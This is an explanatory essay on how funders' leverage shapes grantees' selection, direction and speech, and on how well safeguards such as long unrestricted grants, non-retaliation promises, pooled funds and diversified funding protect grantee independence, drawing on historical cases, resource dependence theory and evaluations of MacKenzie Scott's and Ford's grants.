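# Safeguards that protect grantees' independence from their funders

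## How funders gain influence over grantees, and the six safeguards

Many charities, research institutes, campaigning groups and individual scholars live on grants, money that a foundation, a government or a wealthy donor gives for a purpose and does not expect back. The grantee is the organisation or person who receives the money, and the funder is whoever decides on or supplies it. A grantee that expects to lose money if it displeases its funder has a reason to please it. This gives the funder a power called funder leverage, even if the funder does not use or want it. A director who thinks that a critical article might cost her institute its next grant may leave the article unwritten. This is self-censorship, which means withholding one's view because one expects a penalty for stating it. The MacArthur Foundation acknowledges in *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026) that its relations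 with recipients can involve power imbalances.

Funders and grantees have tried several arrangements that might weaken this pressure. Six come up often: long unrestricted grants, promises not to retaliate, regranting at arm's length, pooled funds, trust-based grantmaking and diversified funding. Most of them could make a grantee's finances steadier, but it is harder to tell whether they change what a grantee is willing to say, because a financially secure organisation can keep just as quiet as an insecure one.

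Grantees' independence matters a good deal in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because many organisations in the field depend on a few large donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In almost all cases it gives at least ten times as much as any other actor, according to *Two Coefficient Givings Beat One Twice as Big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. GiveWell (2017) reports that Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, but Good Ventures is still its main donor. By its own count, Coefficient Giving (2025) has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away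 over $4 billion across all causes, and in 2024 it directed a little over $100 million from other donors. Its staff choose the grants, and Good Ventures or another partner pays for them, so a grantee may worry about offending either.

### From application to renewal

*Grantmaking Process* describes how Coefficient Giving makes grants. A staff member called the grant investigator usually finds the prospective grantee; open calls for applications are the exception. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months examining what the grantee wants to do, what might go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. This takes about twenty hours of the grantee's time. Larger multi-year commitments take four to six months. The investigator then presents the case to senior leadership, who usually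 decide within a week or two. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does the legal checks and pays the grant. In 2024, the median American nonprofit, excluding universities, received its money 22 days after approval. For most grants, the investigator asks for an update about every six months. If the grant is eligible for renewal, a new investigation starts as the end date approaches.

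Grantees seldom need to fear that a funder will punish them by cancelling a grant, though it could happen. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving conditionally approved were later funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. This figure covers only the period between approval and payment, so it leaves out grants that a funder stops partway through. But unless a grant is paid in instalments, the grantee already has the money by the time it says anything the funder might dislike.

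A funder can let a grant lapse without breaking a promise or giving a reason. In *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team gives two years as its standard grant length. If the team decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same annual level to ease the transition, but this is at its sole discretion and not guaranteed. The Howard Gilman Foundation, in *Applying for Renewed Funding*, asks its performing arts grantees to reapply each year unless they hold a multi-year grant. For the first cycle of 2026, they could apply from 17 November to 10 December and heard back in mid-March. The Mott Foundation, in *Types of Support*, asks for the same type of information for a renewal as for the original request, and will not process the renewal while a required report is overdue.

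Even GiveWell, which had helped to found Coefficient Giving, could not take renewal for granted. GiveWell writes on its blog that when Coefficient Giving announced a commitment in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. It did continue, partly because Coefficient Giving revised its estimate of how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations were, and partly because Good Ventures had more money available. Neither reason had anything to do with what GiveWell had said in public. Because so many legitimate considerations affect renewals, a grantee that loses funding after criticising its funder cannot easily tell whether the criticism was a factor, and neither can other grantees who are watching.

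### Selection, direction and speech

A funder can shape a field through selection, the choice of whom to pay, without pressuring anyone. If it pays only the groups whose views it shares, the field will come to resemble the funder even though no grantee has changed its mind. Personal ties also influence selection. Coefficient Giving notes in its conflict-of-interest policy that its investigators often have close ties to the other funders and the grantees in their fields. *How Are Nonprofits Experiencing the Funder-Reported Shift Toward Trust-Based Philanthropy?* reports on focus groups that the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, an American advocacy group, held with twelve nonprofit directors in 2022. A couple of the directors called philanthropy "clubby" and thought the benefits of good grantmaking went mostly to people with an "in".

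Direction is influence over what the grantee works on, and it is sometimes explicit. Coefficient Giving says its internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions of a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, which the investigator then takes back to the grantee. More often, a grantee sees what a foundation is funding this year and changes its plans to fit. One of the focus group directors said that grants go to a specific work area, and if the foundation drops that area, "the funding dries up".

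Speech is what the grantee says in public, especially about the funder. It is the hardest of the three to study. A funder's list of grants shows selection, and successive drafts of a proposal may show direction, but there is no record of the articles that people decided not to write under pressure from a funder.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis used the archives of both sides to reconstruct one case of selection and direction. The grantee was the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then the leading American civil rights organisation, and the funder was the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund. In 1922 Charles Garland, a young man who had at first refused an inheritance of about a million dollars, gave the money to a board of mostly white radicals. He told the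 board not to control the policy of any group it funded, "by promise or by the setting forth of conditions" or in any other way, and for some years the board only responded to applications.

In its first round, the Garland Fund received 320 applications and approved 49. The NAACP won support for its campaign for a federal law against lynching, and was the only group concerned with the rights of African Americans funded in that round. It had few other potential funders because wealthy donors thought it too radical. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and no individual had given it as much as $1,000. By contrast, five foundations supported the National Urban League, which did social service work.

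In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and resolved to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. Five years earlier James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP and the only Black member of the Fund's board, had advised it to put work against lynching first; school funding came last among his five recommendations. In October 1929 a committee of the Fund proposed a budget of about $300,000, in which the smallest item was $10,000 for work against lynching. A $100,000 version in 1930 dropped lynching and proposed lawsuits over education, segregated railway cars, jury discrimination and residential segregation. The board passed it by six votes to five. The stock market crash then reduced the Fund's assets, and it finally paid barely $30,000, according to the legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal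 History*. By 1934 the campaign covered only schools. Twenty years later it ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated public schooling.

Francis calls this "movement capture" and supports the claim with two kinds of evidence. She coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 by subject. Racial violence received more attention than labour, education or voting in every year to 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. She also read the letters. In March 1930 Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the Fund's board, scolded Walter White of the NAACP for his delay over cost estimates. Francis reads the delay as deliberate resistance. White answered that the NAACP had already set out its costs and asked Ernst to say what he wanted. When White sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he said he had "no pride of authorship".

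The letters are better evidence of the funder's influence than the minutes, because a board that has won money for a school campaign will spend its meetings on schools, whoever first had the idea. Francis grants that the NAACP kept pressing Congress for a law against lynching, on a smaller scale, and that it was partly doing what it had to do to survive. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, rejects the word "capture". He once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, and now prefers "mutual remaking", in which labour and Black organisations changed one another through the Fund. He also reports that the Fund's committees had near-absolute sway over grants in their domains, and that a growing share of the money went to projects that insiders sponsored. Johnson sat on the committee that drafted the NAACP plan, so the grantee was represented on the funder's side. But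 once the Fund had approved the grant, the joint committee that oversaw it had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP. The letters make it hard to doubt that Ernst shaped the plan, but the record can't settle whether the NAACP would have turned to schools without him.

Garland had promised in writing not to interfere, but within seven years the board abandoned that promise by changing its procedure at what Francis calls a relatively uneventful meeting. The objections she found from White and Johnson are in memos and private letters.

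### The six safeguards

An unrestricted grant, also called general operating support, is money that the grantee may spend on anything within its mission, and a multi-year grant commits the funder for two years or more. Suppose a foundation promises a food bank $50,000 a year for five years. The manager can spend it on rent, wages or a van, and she applies once instead of five times. The lack of restrictions helps the food bank set its own direction. The length of the grant makes it easier to speak freely, since a renewal four years off is less frightening than one next spring. By contrast, under the rules in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee with a restricted grant must return any money it has not spent or committed by the end date unless it obtains an extension.

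In a non-retaliation commitment, the funder promises not to hold criticism or disagreement against a grantee. A similar workplace rule bars employers from punishing people for reporting harassment, and Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team requires most of its grantees to adopt that rule for their own staff. A commitment between funder and grantee would protect speech more directly than any of the other five safeguards, but it would be hard to enforce. The kind of harassment policy the team requires includes a complaints procedure and someone to adjudicate, while a grantee that is refused renewal usually has neither.

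Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. A businessman who wants to support youth sport might give $200,000 to his town's community foundation and let its committee pick the clubs. The arrangement is at arm's length if he takes no part in the choice and cannot overrule it. A club that opposes his new car park then has little to fear from him. This should make the clubs freer to criticise the donor, though they may become more careful about criticising the committee. Funders also regrant for reasons unrelated to independence. In 2022 Coefficient Giving awarded $150 million to the Gates Foundation and other organisations to regrant in areas where they had greater expertise.

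In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and a single process decides on the grants. An office collection for a colleague in hospital works the same way, since she gets one envelope and owes nobody in particular. Coefficient Giving brought together twelve philanthropic partners who committed over $125 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning. Pooling is meant to limit donors' influence over which grantees are selected, because no donor decides alone, and over what grantees say, because one offended donor cannot end a grant by leaving. How well it does either depends on who runs the process and how evenly the donors contribute.

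Trust-based philanthropy is a set of norms for the whole relationship. A funder that follows them might telephone a homeless shelter twice a year and read the annual report that the shelter already publishes, where another funder would send a long form. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, in *Six Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking*, states the norms as follows:

- "Give multi-year, unrestricted funding", so that grantees can decide where they most need the money.
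- "Do the homework": the funder, and not the applicant, bears the burden of getting acquainted.
- "Simplify and streamline paperwork", with more dialogue and fewer long applications and reports.
- "Be transparent and responsive", which includes openness about the funder's own power.
- "Solicit and act on feedback" from grantees and communities.
- "Offer support beyond the check", meaning help with leadership, capacity and organisational health.

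Flexible money protects grantees' control over their direction, and requests for feedback encourage them to speak up, at least to the funder. But none of the six practices includes a promise that a critic will keep its grant. Funders can also adopt the practices superficially. Directors in the 2022 focus groups found their trust-based funders "liberating", but they also complained of foundations that made one-off unrestricted grants and called themselves trust-based. Trust-based funders had recommended the participants, so the praise was to be expected and the complaint deserves more weight.

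The last safeguard, diversified funding, is largely within the grantee's control. It is measured by the funding share, the fraction of a grantee's budget that comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have supported GiveWell's operations under a cap of 20% of its operating expenses, so that GiveWell could carry on without them. A low share is meant to protect both the grantee's direction and its speech, because a grantee can more freely refuse or criticise a funder whose money it could do without. In AI safety, the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A list of funders doesn't show how much each one gives, though, and a grantee with five funders still depends heavily on one that provides four-fifths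 of its budget.

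## Theory: what each safeguard can and cannot protect

The case for diversified funding is one application of resource dependence theory, which organisation scholars developed in the 1970s. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) examined how outside pressures constrain organisations and how managers can respond. They argued that an organisation tends to yield to whoever controls the resources it needs.

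Their argument builds on a rule that the sociologist Richard Emerson stated in 1962 and that Nienhüser (2008) summarises in *Resource Dependence Theory*. An actor depends more on another when it has a stronger want for what the other controls, and less when it can more easily get the same thing elsewhere. A museum that gets most of its income from one foundation depends heavily on that foundation, but less so if three others would be willing to replace the funding.

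Pfeffer and Salancik added that even a small resource is critical if the organisation could not keep going without it. A funder that covers only 5% of a clinic's budget has real power if that money pays for the clinic's insurance. They also stressed that managers act on their own interpretation of ambiguous events, so a funder can hold leverage that it never uses.

In Nienhüser's account, giving in to an outsider's demands can attract more of them, because an outsider that has got its way once expects to succeed again. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, give the example of a researcher who relies on one foundation and complies when it changes its requirements. Jaquette also quotes Pfeffer and Salancik's view that the most direct solution is to depend on a variety of exchanges and less on any single one.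 Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank the remedies by how tightly they bind the organisation. Keeping alternative suppliers binds it least. Giving a supplier's representative a seat on the board binds it more, because the organisation trades some control for support.

Scholars disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb point out that the original studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for a single firm. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer on the criticism that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Much of this research was about companies. The theory is a good guide to what makes a grantee vulnerable, but it doesn't prove that vulnerable grantees keep quiet.

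### The expected cost of speaking

Pfeffer and Salancik wrote in prose and did not set out a formal system, but a rough formula can express the main idea for a grantee that is thinking of criticising its funder:

expected yearly loss = p × s × (1 − q) × B

Here p is the grantee's estimate of the chance that the criticism will lose it a renewal it would otherwise have received, s is the funding share, q is the fraction of the lost money that the grantee could replace in time, and B is the grantee's yearly budget. Emerson's two conditions correspond to s and (1 − q), and p allows for the manager's beliefs.

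A hypothetical research institute has a budget of $2 million, 80% of it from one foundation. The director thinks that a critical article carries a 10% risk of ending the grant, and that she could replace a quarter of the money in time. The institute's expected loss is 10% × 80% × 75% × $2 million, or $120,000 a year. The table shows how the expected loss changes if the risk and budget stay the same.

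| Invented case | Share at risk | Replaceable in time (q) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant funder | 80% | 25% | $120,000 |
| Smaller share, and the other funders decide separately | 30% | 25% | $45,000 |
| Smaller share, but funders with another 50% of the budget follow the first half the time | 30% + half of 50% = 55% | 25% | $82,500 |
| One dominant funder with a long grant, which leaves time to find other money | 80% | 60% | $64,000 |

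An expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. In the first case, the institute has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $1.2 million, which is 60% of its budget and might close it. With a funding share of 30%, the bad outcome is a loss of $450,000, which would be painful but probably survivable. Most directors would fear closure out of proportion to the sum involved, so a lower share probably does more for them than the fall in expected loss from $120,000 to $45,000 suggests.

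The formula also covers only what the institute could lose by speaking. The director will weigh that loss against what she thinks the article would achieve. Even an institute with nothing to lose may keep quiet because the issue is minor or because the programme officer is a friend.

### Which term each safeguard changes

Diversified funding lowers s. It may also raise q, because a grantee that already knows five funders can ask the other four for more if one withdraws. But new funders can also influence a grantee's work. In Jaquette's example, a university that loses federal research money turns to tuition and private donors, and the staff who bring in that money gain a larger say over its mission. Similarly, a grantee may become freer to criticise its old funder while its work drifts towards the interests of its new ones. But a grantee with several funders can also turn down one funder's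 demand by pointing to a conflicting demand from another.

A long grant raises q. If the money is also unrestricted, the grantee can raise q further by using it to hire a fundraiser or build a reserve. But the protection wears off. By the last year of a five-year grant, a director is back where she started unless she used the earlier years to find other money. A long grant does not reduce s, and may increase it if a comfortable director stops looking for other funders.

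A non-retaliation commitment can change only p. If the institute's director believed the promise enough to halve her estimate of the risk, her expected loss would fall from $120,000 to $60,000, slightly less than with the long grant. If she didn't believe it at all, the loss would stay at $120,000.

Regranting at arm's length brings p close to zero for criticism of the donor. But the intermediary now provides 80% of the budget, so if p and q stay the same, criticising the intermediary has the same $120,000 expected loss that criticising the foundation had before.

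A pooled fund splits the share among its donors. If the invented institute gets its 80% from a pool with five equal donors, and one leaves because it was offended, the institute loses 16% of its budget. At the same p and q, the expected loss from offending that donor is $24,000. If the donor supplies four-fifths of the pool, the expected loss is $96,000. Offending the people who run the pool would still put the whole 80% at risk.

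Trust-based grantmaking has no separate term. Its long, flexible grants raise q, and its openness to feedback may lower p. Light reporting saves the grantee time but has little to do with speech. A warm relationship with a funder might make criticism harder, because few people like to embarrass someone who has treated them well.

### Why promises are hard to believe

A grantee has few ways to check a funder's promise not to retaliate. If the funder turns down a critic, it can say that it would have done so without the criticism. Voters have a similar problem with politicians, as the Yale law professor Ian Ayres explains in *Should Campaign Donors Be Identified?* (2001). It is very hard to infer improper influence from a donation, because the politician can say that he would have acted the same way without it.

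Suppose a foundation refuses 30% of renewals for ordinary reasons, but secretly penalises critics and so refuses 40% of theirs. Three in four of the critics it turns down would have lost their grants anyway. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the foundation punishes critics should be only about 57% confident after seeing it refuse one. To reliably tell a 40% refusal rate from a 30% one, the observer would need to follow well over a hundred critics. Few foundations have anywhere near that many, especially if their grantees are afraid to speak.

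Even the funder may not know whether its refusal to renew a grant was retaliation. A programme officer whom a grantee has embarrassed may start to notice flaws in the grantee's work that she would once have overlooked, and may sincerely think she refused the renewal on its merits. So a funder can promise in good faith not to retaliate and still break that promise.

A signed multi-year grant avoids part of this problem, because the grantee needs to trust the promise only when the grant comes up for renewal. Funders could make the promise more believable by giving outsiders a way to check it. For example, a foundation could let an independent reviewer read its reasons for refusing grants to critics, or publish how often it renews critics' grants.

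### When several funders behave like one

In the invented example, cutting the funding share to 30% reduces the institute's expected losses by $75,000 if its funders decide separately, and by half as much if the others tend to follow the first. Funders can make similar decisions without agreeing to. Two foundations may consult the same expert before they enter a field, or their staff may have trained together and share a view of what good work looks like.

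Donors may also owe their wealth to the same source. If an institute's five donors each provide 20% of its budget and all made their fortunes at one software company, a report calling for the company's break-up may offend all five. A fall in the company's share price could also cut all five grants, even if the institute has offended nobody.

Shared views also make lost money harder to replace, because the funders a grantee would approach next often agree with the one it lost. If q falls from 25% to 10% when other funders follow the first, the expected loss rises from $82,500 to $99,000, not far below the loss with a single dominant funder.

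Having many donors has some experimental support. Fang, Shapiro and Zillante (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Alternative Campaign Finance Systems*, ran laboratory elections in which a participant played a candidate who received donations and then chose a policy. They varied the number of donors from one to three, and what the candidate and voters could see. Candidates who could see who had donated chose policies that favoured the donors, but each donor had less influence when there were more of them. The experiment did not test donors who share an adviser or a source of wealth, so it supports diversification only among donors who decide separately. Even then, grantees in a field cannot all keep their reliance on each funder low if one funder supplies most of the field's money.

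### Keeping the powerful side ignorant

A promise relies on a powerful party not to act on what it knows. Another approach is to keep the information from that party. *The Donation Booth* (Ayres and Bulow 1998) argues that the law should make all campaign contributions anonymous, even to the candidates. Its model is the secret ballot, which makes votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted.

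In Ayres's later description, donors would mail their money to blind trusts run by private trust companies. Every week or two, each trust would tell the candidate the total it had received, but would not identify anyone as having given more than $200. Anyone could claim to have given $50,000, whether or not they had, and a donor could not prove it by mailing the cheque in front of a campaign official, because donors would have ten days to cancel. Some years after the candidate left office, auditors would open the trusts' books. Ayres argued that this would make it hard for politicians to reward donors, and would protect people from politicians who threaten them to extract donations.

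Fang and colleagues' laboratory elections included a version of this system. When donors were anonymous to the candidate, larger donations did not move the candidate further towards the donors' preferred policies. But donors also gave the least when they were anonymous, whether there were one, two or three of them.

According to *The Secret Refund Booth* (Ackerman and Ayres, 2006), Chile became the first country to put a partial version into law in 2003. A donor paid money into an election commission account at a bank and got a receipt showing the amount but no name. The donor then took the receipt to the commission's office, entered a curtained booth, wrote down the name of a party or candidate and put the paper in a box. Larger donors could choose disclosure instead, but 86% of contributions above about $680 in the 2004 municipal elections were anonymous.

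The secrecy depended on there being many donors. Sunlight Foundation's *Snap Shot Chile* (2014) puts these reserved donations at almost 97% of campaign financing in 2013, but only 297 companies and 12 people had given them in the previous two elections. The sums were so large and the donors so few that many people suspected candidates knew who was paying them. That account presents the case made by Ciudadano Inteligente, a Chilean group that was campaigning to change the law, and contains more suspicion than proof.

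Chile ended the system in 2016 after a series of financing scandals (Carrasco, Cabezas and Pérez 2023, *¿Cuánto importa el dinero en política?*). The scandals are weak evidence against the booth, because they largely concerned money that companies paid outside legal channels.

The political scientist Mayer (2001), in *Answering Ayres*, doubted that anonymity could work even in a large country. He argued that donors and politicians deal with one another for years and a donor caught in a lie would lose all credibility, so candidates would believe what donors told them in private and only the public would not know who gave. Tawil (2001), in *Another Approach to Anonymity*, objected that candidates and the trusts' managers would both gain from illicit disclosure. Laboratory elections cannot settle whether anonymity would work, because their participants have no long relationships to protect.

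The design has to be reversed for grants. In politics it hides donors from the recipient, who hands out the favours, but in grantmaking it must hide recipients from the funder, which rewards and punishes them. A donor could give to a fund whose managers do not disclose which organisations received its money, or disclose it only after several years, like the delayed audit in Ayres's plan. The donor would then find it hard to use its money against a particular critic.

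But hiding grantees' identities from a funder has a bigger drawback than hiding donors' identities from a politician, who can govern without knowing who paid for the campaign. A funder cannot judge an application without knowing who would do the work, and most of the information it could use to punish a critic is information it needs to choose well. It can avoid having that information only if someone else chooses the grantees, who then depend on that person.

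Ayres could also say that his plan respected what his colleague Bruce Ackerman called the "brute property" argument, the feeling that people may spend their own money on any candidate they like, because donors would still choose their candidate. Donors to a blind grant fund would give up the choice of grantee. The public would also lose useful information. Mayer notes that voters judge candidates partly by who supports them, and readers of a think tank's report have similar reasons to want to know who paid for it.

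Separating the person who pays from the person who decides is the part of the plan that carries over best, and regranting and pooled funds already do this to some extent. Secrecy adds little in a field with a handful of large donors, because people can guess who paid for what even more easily than Chilean candidates could.

### The case for funder discretion

Funders also have good reasons to keep some of the power that these safeguards would take away. A foundation holds its money for a purpose, and its trustees have to answer for how well they spend it. If an institute's studies are careless, the foundation should be able to stop paying for them, even if the institute has criticised the foundation. The criticism may even be evidence of poor research, for example if it relies on invented figures.

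A rule that protected critics too strongly would also invite abuse. A grantee that expected a refusal could publish an attack a month before the decision and then call the refusal revenge. Long grants can make mistakes harder to correct, since a foundation that discovers in the first year of a five-year grant that it chose badly may have to pay for four more years.

These arguments support a funder's right to judge the work, and most advocates of non-retaliation would accept that right. It is harder to reconcile with non-retaliation when the grantees are think tanks and campaign groups, whose opinions are their work. A funder that comes to believe a policy is harmful has no obvious duty to keep paying a group to promote it. But if the funder stops, other grantees will learn that they can lose their grants by disagreeing. A promise not to punish criticism of the funder itself is easier to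 keep, because the funder can overlook such criticism without paying for advocacy it opposes.

None of the six safeguards removes selection. The formula covers only organisations that already have a grant and could lose its renewal, so it leaves out groups that no funder has ever chosen. Regranting and pooling hand the choice to other people, but the donors still decide which intermediary or pool to fund. Some safeguards might make selection stricter, because a funder about to commit for five years and promise to tolerate criticism has more reason to choose people who already agree with it.

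Ayres conceded that his own plan had a similar limit. Wealthy donors who give to candidates they already agree with do not change those candidates' minds, but they do make them more likely to win. He accepted that even perfect anonymity would leave the wealthy with a disproportionate voice.

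## Surveys and evaluations of long, unrestricted grants

In theory, a long unrestricted grant makes it less risky for grantees to offend a funder. Researchers have followed two large groups of organisations that received such grants. The first group received very large gifts from MacKenzie Scott, an American novelist with a fortune from Amazon. The second, a set of social justice organisations, received grants from the Ford Foundation through a programme called BUILD. The researchers asked both groups many questions about money and strategy but very few about what they felt able to say.

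### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

By early 2025 Scott had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American organisation that surveys and advises foundations, studied the effects for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, February 2025), draws on two surveys and on tax returns. In June 2024 the Center surveyed leaders of organisations that had received a gift, and 813 of 1,894 replied (43%). That autumn it surveyed the heads of American foundations that give at least $5 million a year, and 243 of 777 replied (31%). It also compared the tax returns of up to 1,087 recipients with those of up to 1,666 similar nonprofits that had received nothing from Scott.

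Scott's team chose the organisations in this study through what it calls quiet research, and the gift surprised many of them. They could spend it on anything, over any period, and had to report little or nothing afterwards. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. At the larger foundations in the Center's records, the median grant is $123,000. Scott's median gift fell from $8 million in 2020 to $4 million in 2023 and early 2024.

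The gifts strengthened recipients' finances. Two years after the gift, the median recipient held twice as many months of expenses in reserve as the median comparison organisation. One leader's organisation had built up three months of reserves for the first time in its fifty years. Most recipients also spent slowly. By mid-2024, those funded in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of the gift, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything.

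The gift itself explains some of the gap in reserves. A gift worth 77% of a year's budget pays for about nine months of expenses, so an organisation that saves most of it will have large reserves even if nothing else changes. Fundraising is more informative, because it depends on other donors. The median recipient's spending on fundraising rose by 40% in two years, while it hardly changed at the comparison organisations. Recipients' total revenue two years after the gift was almost $5 million higher at the median.

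The comparison is weaker than its size suggests. The researchers matched organisations on budget, field and mix of income, but not on the stable finances, good track records and experienced leaders for which Scott's team had picked the recipients. Such organisations might have outgrown their peers anyway. The researchers also counted each recipient's years from the date of its gift, but used 2020 to 2023 for every comparison organisation. Only 512 recipients had filed returns for the second year after the gift, and these had received their money early, when the gifts were largest. The gifts surely account for most of the extra reserves, but it is harder to say how much of the extra revenue came from them.

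### Asking for better terms

Half of the leaders said the gift had made fundraising easier, and 13% said it had made it harder. The researchers also asked whether the gift had changed how the organisation dealt with other funders. Leaders could choose as many answers as applied.

| Change since the gift | Share of 781 leaders |
|---|---|
| Cited the gift to other funders as a sign of credibility | 61% |
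| Broadened their range of funders | 39% |
| Request larger sums than before | 38% |
| Request unrestricted money more often | 36% |
| Pursue grants that are a better match for their values and strategy | 29% |
| Refused one or more grants that were a poor match for their values and strategy | 10% |
| Refused one or more grants because of the restrictions | 4% |
| Changed nothing | 17% |

More than a third of leaders became bolder with other funders. One said that she and her colleagues now had the confidence to ask for what they needed, "not just the dollars on offer". But in all three years of the study, leaders most often reported that the amount they received in unrestricted foundation grants had stayed the same.

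The study's most direct evidence that money can free a grantee from a funder's direction is that about 78 leaders had turned down a grant that didn't fit, and about 31 had turned one down because of its restrictions. It is hard to know whether these numbers are large or small, because the researchers did not ask how many organisations had refused grants before Scott's gift, or how many had since received an offer they would have liked to refuse. A food bank, for example, has no reason to refuse its funders' grants if they have always wanted it to run a food bank.

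The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Data Collection Instruments* (2025) contains the full wording of both surveys. The nonprofit survey has 80 numbered items, on topics including staff burnout, debt and the leader's confidence. None covers whether the gift made the leader more willing to criticise a funder, publish a finding that a funder would dislike, or disagree with a funder in private. The only options about refusing funders are the two in the table.

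The survey's findings on advocacy are its closest evidence about grantees' speech. Of the leaders who described how they used the gift for programmes, 27% had spent or would spend some of it on advocacy. Of those who had used it to advance equity, 42% said it had allowed them to begin, improve or expand their policy and advocacy work. This advocacy is aimed mostly at governments and the public, so a tenants' group that campaigns harder against its city council may be just as careful as before about criticising its funder.

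About half of the leaders also said the gift had let them take risks they would not otherwise have considered, but these were mostly new programmes. The researchers asked foundation leaders whether funders would have more or less opportunity to discuss their ideas with nonprofits if large, unrestricted, multi-year grants became common. They did not ask nonprofits whether such grants would make it easier to say what they thought of those ideas.

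Scott has less leverage over these organisations than a foundation whose grants come up for renewal. The recipients already have the money and usually don't have to apply to her again. But some have received more than one gift, and the others may hope for a second.

### The Ford Foundation's BUILD grants

The Ford Foundation launched BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks) in 2016. It gave about 300 social justice organisations around the world flexible five-year grants, partly meant to strengthen the organisations themselves, for example their leadership, accounts or strategy. Unlike Scott, Ford had its programme officers, the staff who manage grants, stay in touch with grantees, and it decided at the end of the five years whether to renew.

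Ford commissioned the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate the programme twice. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) covers the first four years of work. Developmental evaluators report results to the people running a programme while it is under way, and start from those people's aims. This helps to improve the programme but gives the evaluators less distance from it. Through surveys, interviews, site visits and workshops, 229 grantees took part. Of those surveyed in 2021, 83% said their organisation was more financially resilient than when the grant began, and 65% credited BUILD with making their dealings with their programme officer more open and trusting.

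The second evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), surveyed all 289 organisations whose first grant dated from 2016 to 2019 and received 110 usable responses (38%). American groups made up 57% of the grantees but only 38% of the respondents. The evaluators also conducted in-depth interviews with 27 grantees and held four focus groups. They had no control group and wrote that the nature of Ford's grantmaking made one impossible. They also could not separate BUILD's effect from that of other long, flexible grants some organisations held.

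In 2024, 85% of respondents said they were more financially resilient than before BUILD. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues present this as a rise from 76% in 2021. But Bisiaux and colleagues reported the 2021 figure as 83% overall and 76% for grantees in the Global South, such as those in Africa, Latin America and Indonesia. If 83% is the right starting point, the rise is two points, well within the survey's six-point margin of error.

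The evaluators checked these answers against financial statements where they could get them, measuring how many months an organisation could survive on its liquid reserves without new money. Of the 22 organisations with adequate records, 17 had increased their reserves over the grant and five had seen them fall. The median organisation gained 3.7 months. This is a useful amount, since Ford had found that 40% of its grantees had less than three months of reserves before BUILD. However, 22 organisations are a small and perhaps unusually well-documented group.

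### Strategy and bargaining

BUILD's evaluators defined financial resilience as the freedom to make financial decisions and run programmes in line with the organisation's own objectives, without having to implement the priorities of funders, governments or public opinion. By this definition, which comes close to independence, an organisation could be resilient without holding larger reserves. One grantee counted its ability to pass BUILD money on to its partners as resilience, though its own balance sheet did not improve.

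The evidence on direction is fairly strong. 94% of respondents said that BUILD had strengthened their strategies, and 78% said that it had done so to a large extent. One of the clearest examples is FUNDAR, a Mexican organisation that works on democracy and citizen participation. In 2014 police in the state of Guerrero abducted 43 students from a teachers' college at Ayotzinapa, allegedly in league with organised criminals, and later evidence implicated the army. FUNDAR had never worked with the families of victims. Its staff told the evaluators that BUILD allowed them to take up the case, and that organisations without such support might not have been able to. Confronting the state in this way took some independence, but it does not show whether FUNDAR would have confronted Ford.

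BUILD grantees also had more success than Scott's recipients in changing other funders' terms. The share who said that BUILD had helped them persuade another funder to make a grant longer or more flexible rose from 31% in 2019 to 53% in 2021 and 54% in 2024. The pandemic began between the first two surveys, and many funders loosened their terms without being asked, which may have made some of the grantees' persuasion easier. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 27% of foundations were giving more multi-year general support in 2021 than before the pandemic.

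A large grant from one funder can also discourage others from giving. Only 4% of respondents said that a funder had cited BUILD as a reason not to give, but when the evaluators listed possible bad effects, 13% chose funders pulling back because BUILD grantees seemed to have enough money. Funders evidently do not always state this reason, so a grantee can suspect it but seldom confirm it, as when a funder does not renew a critic's grant.

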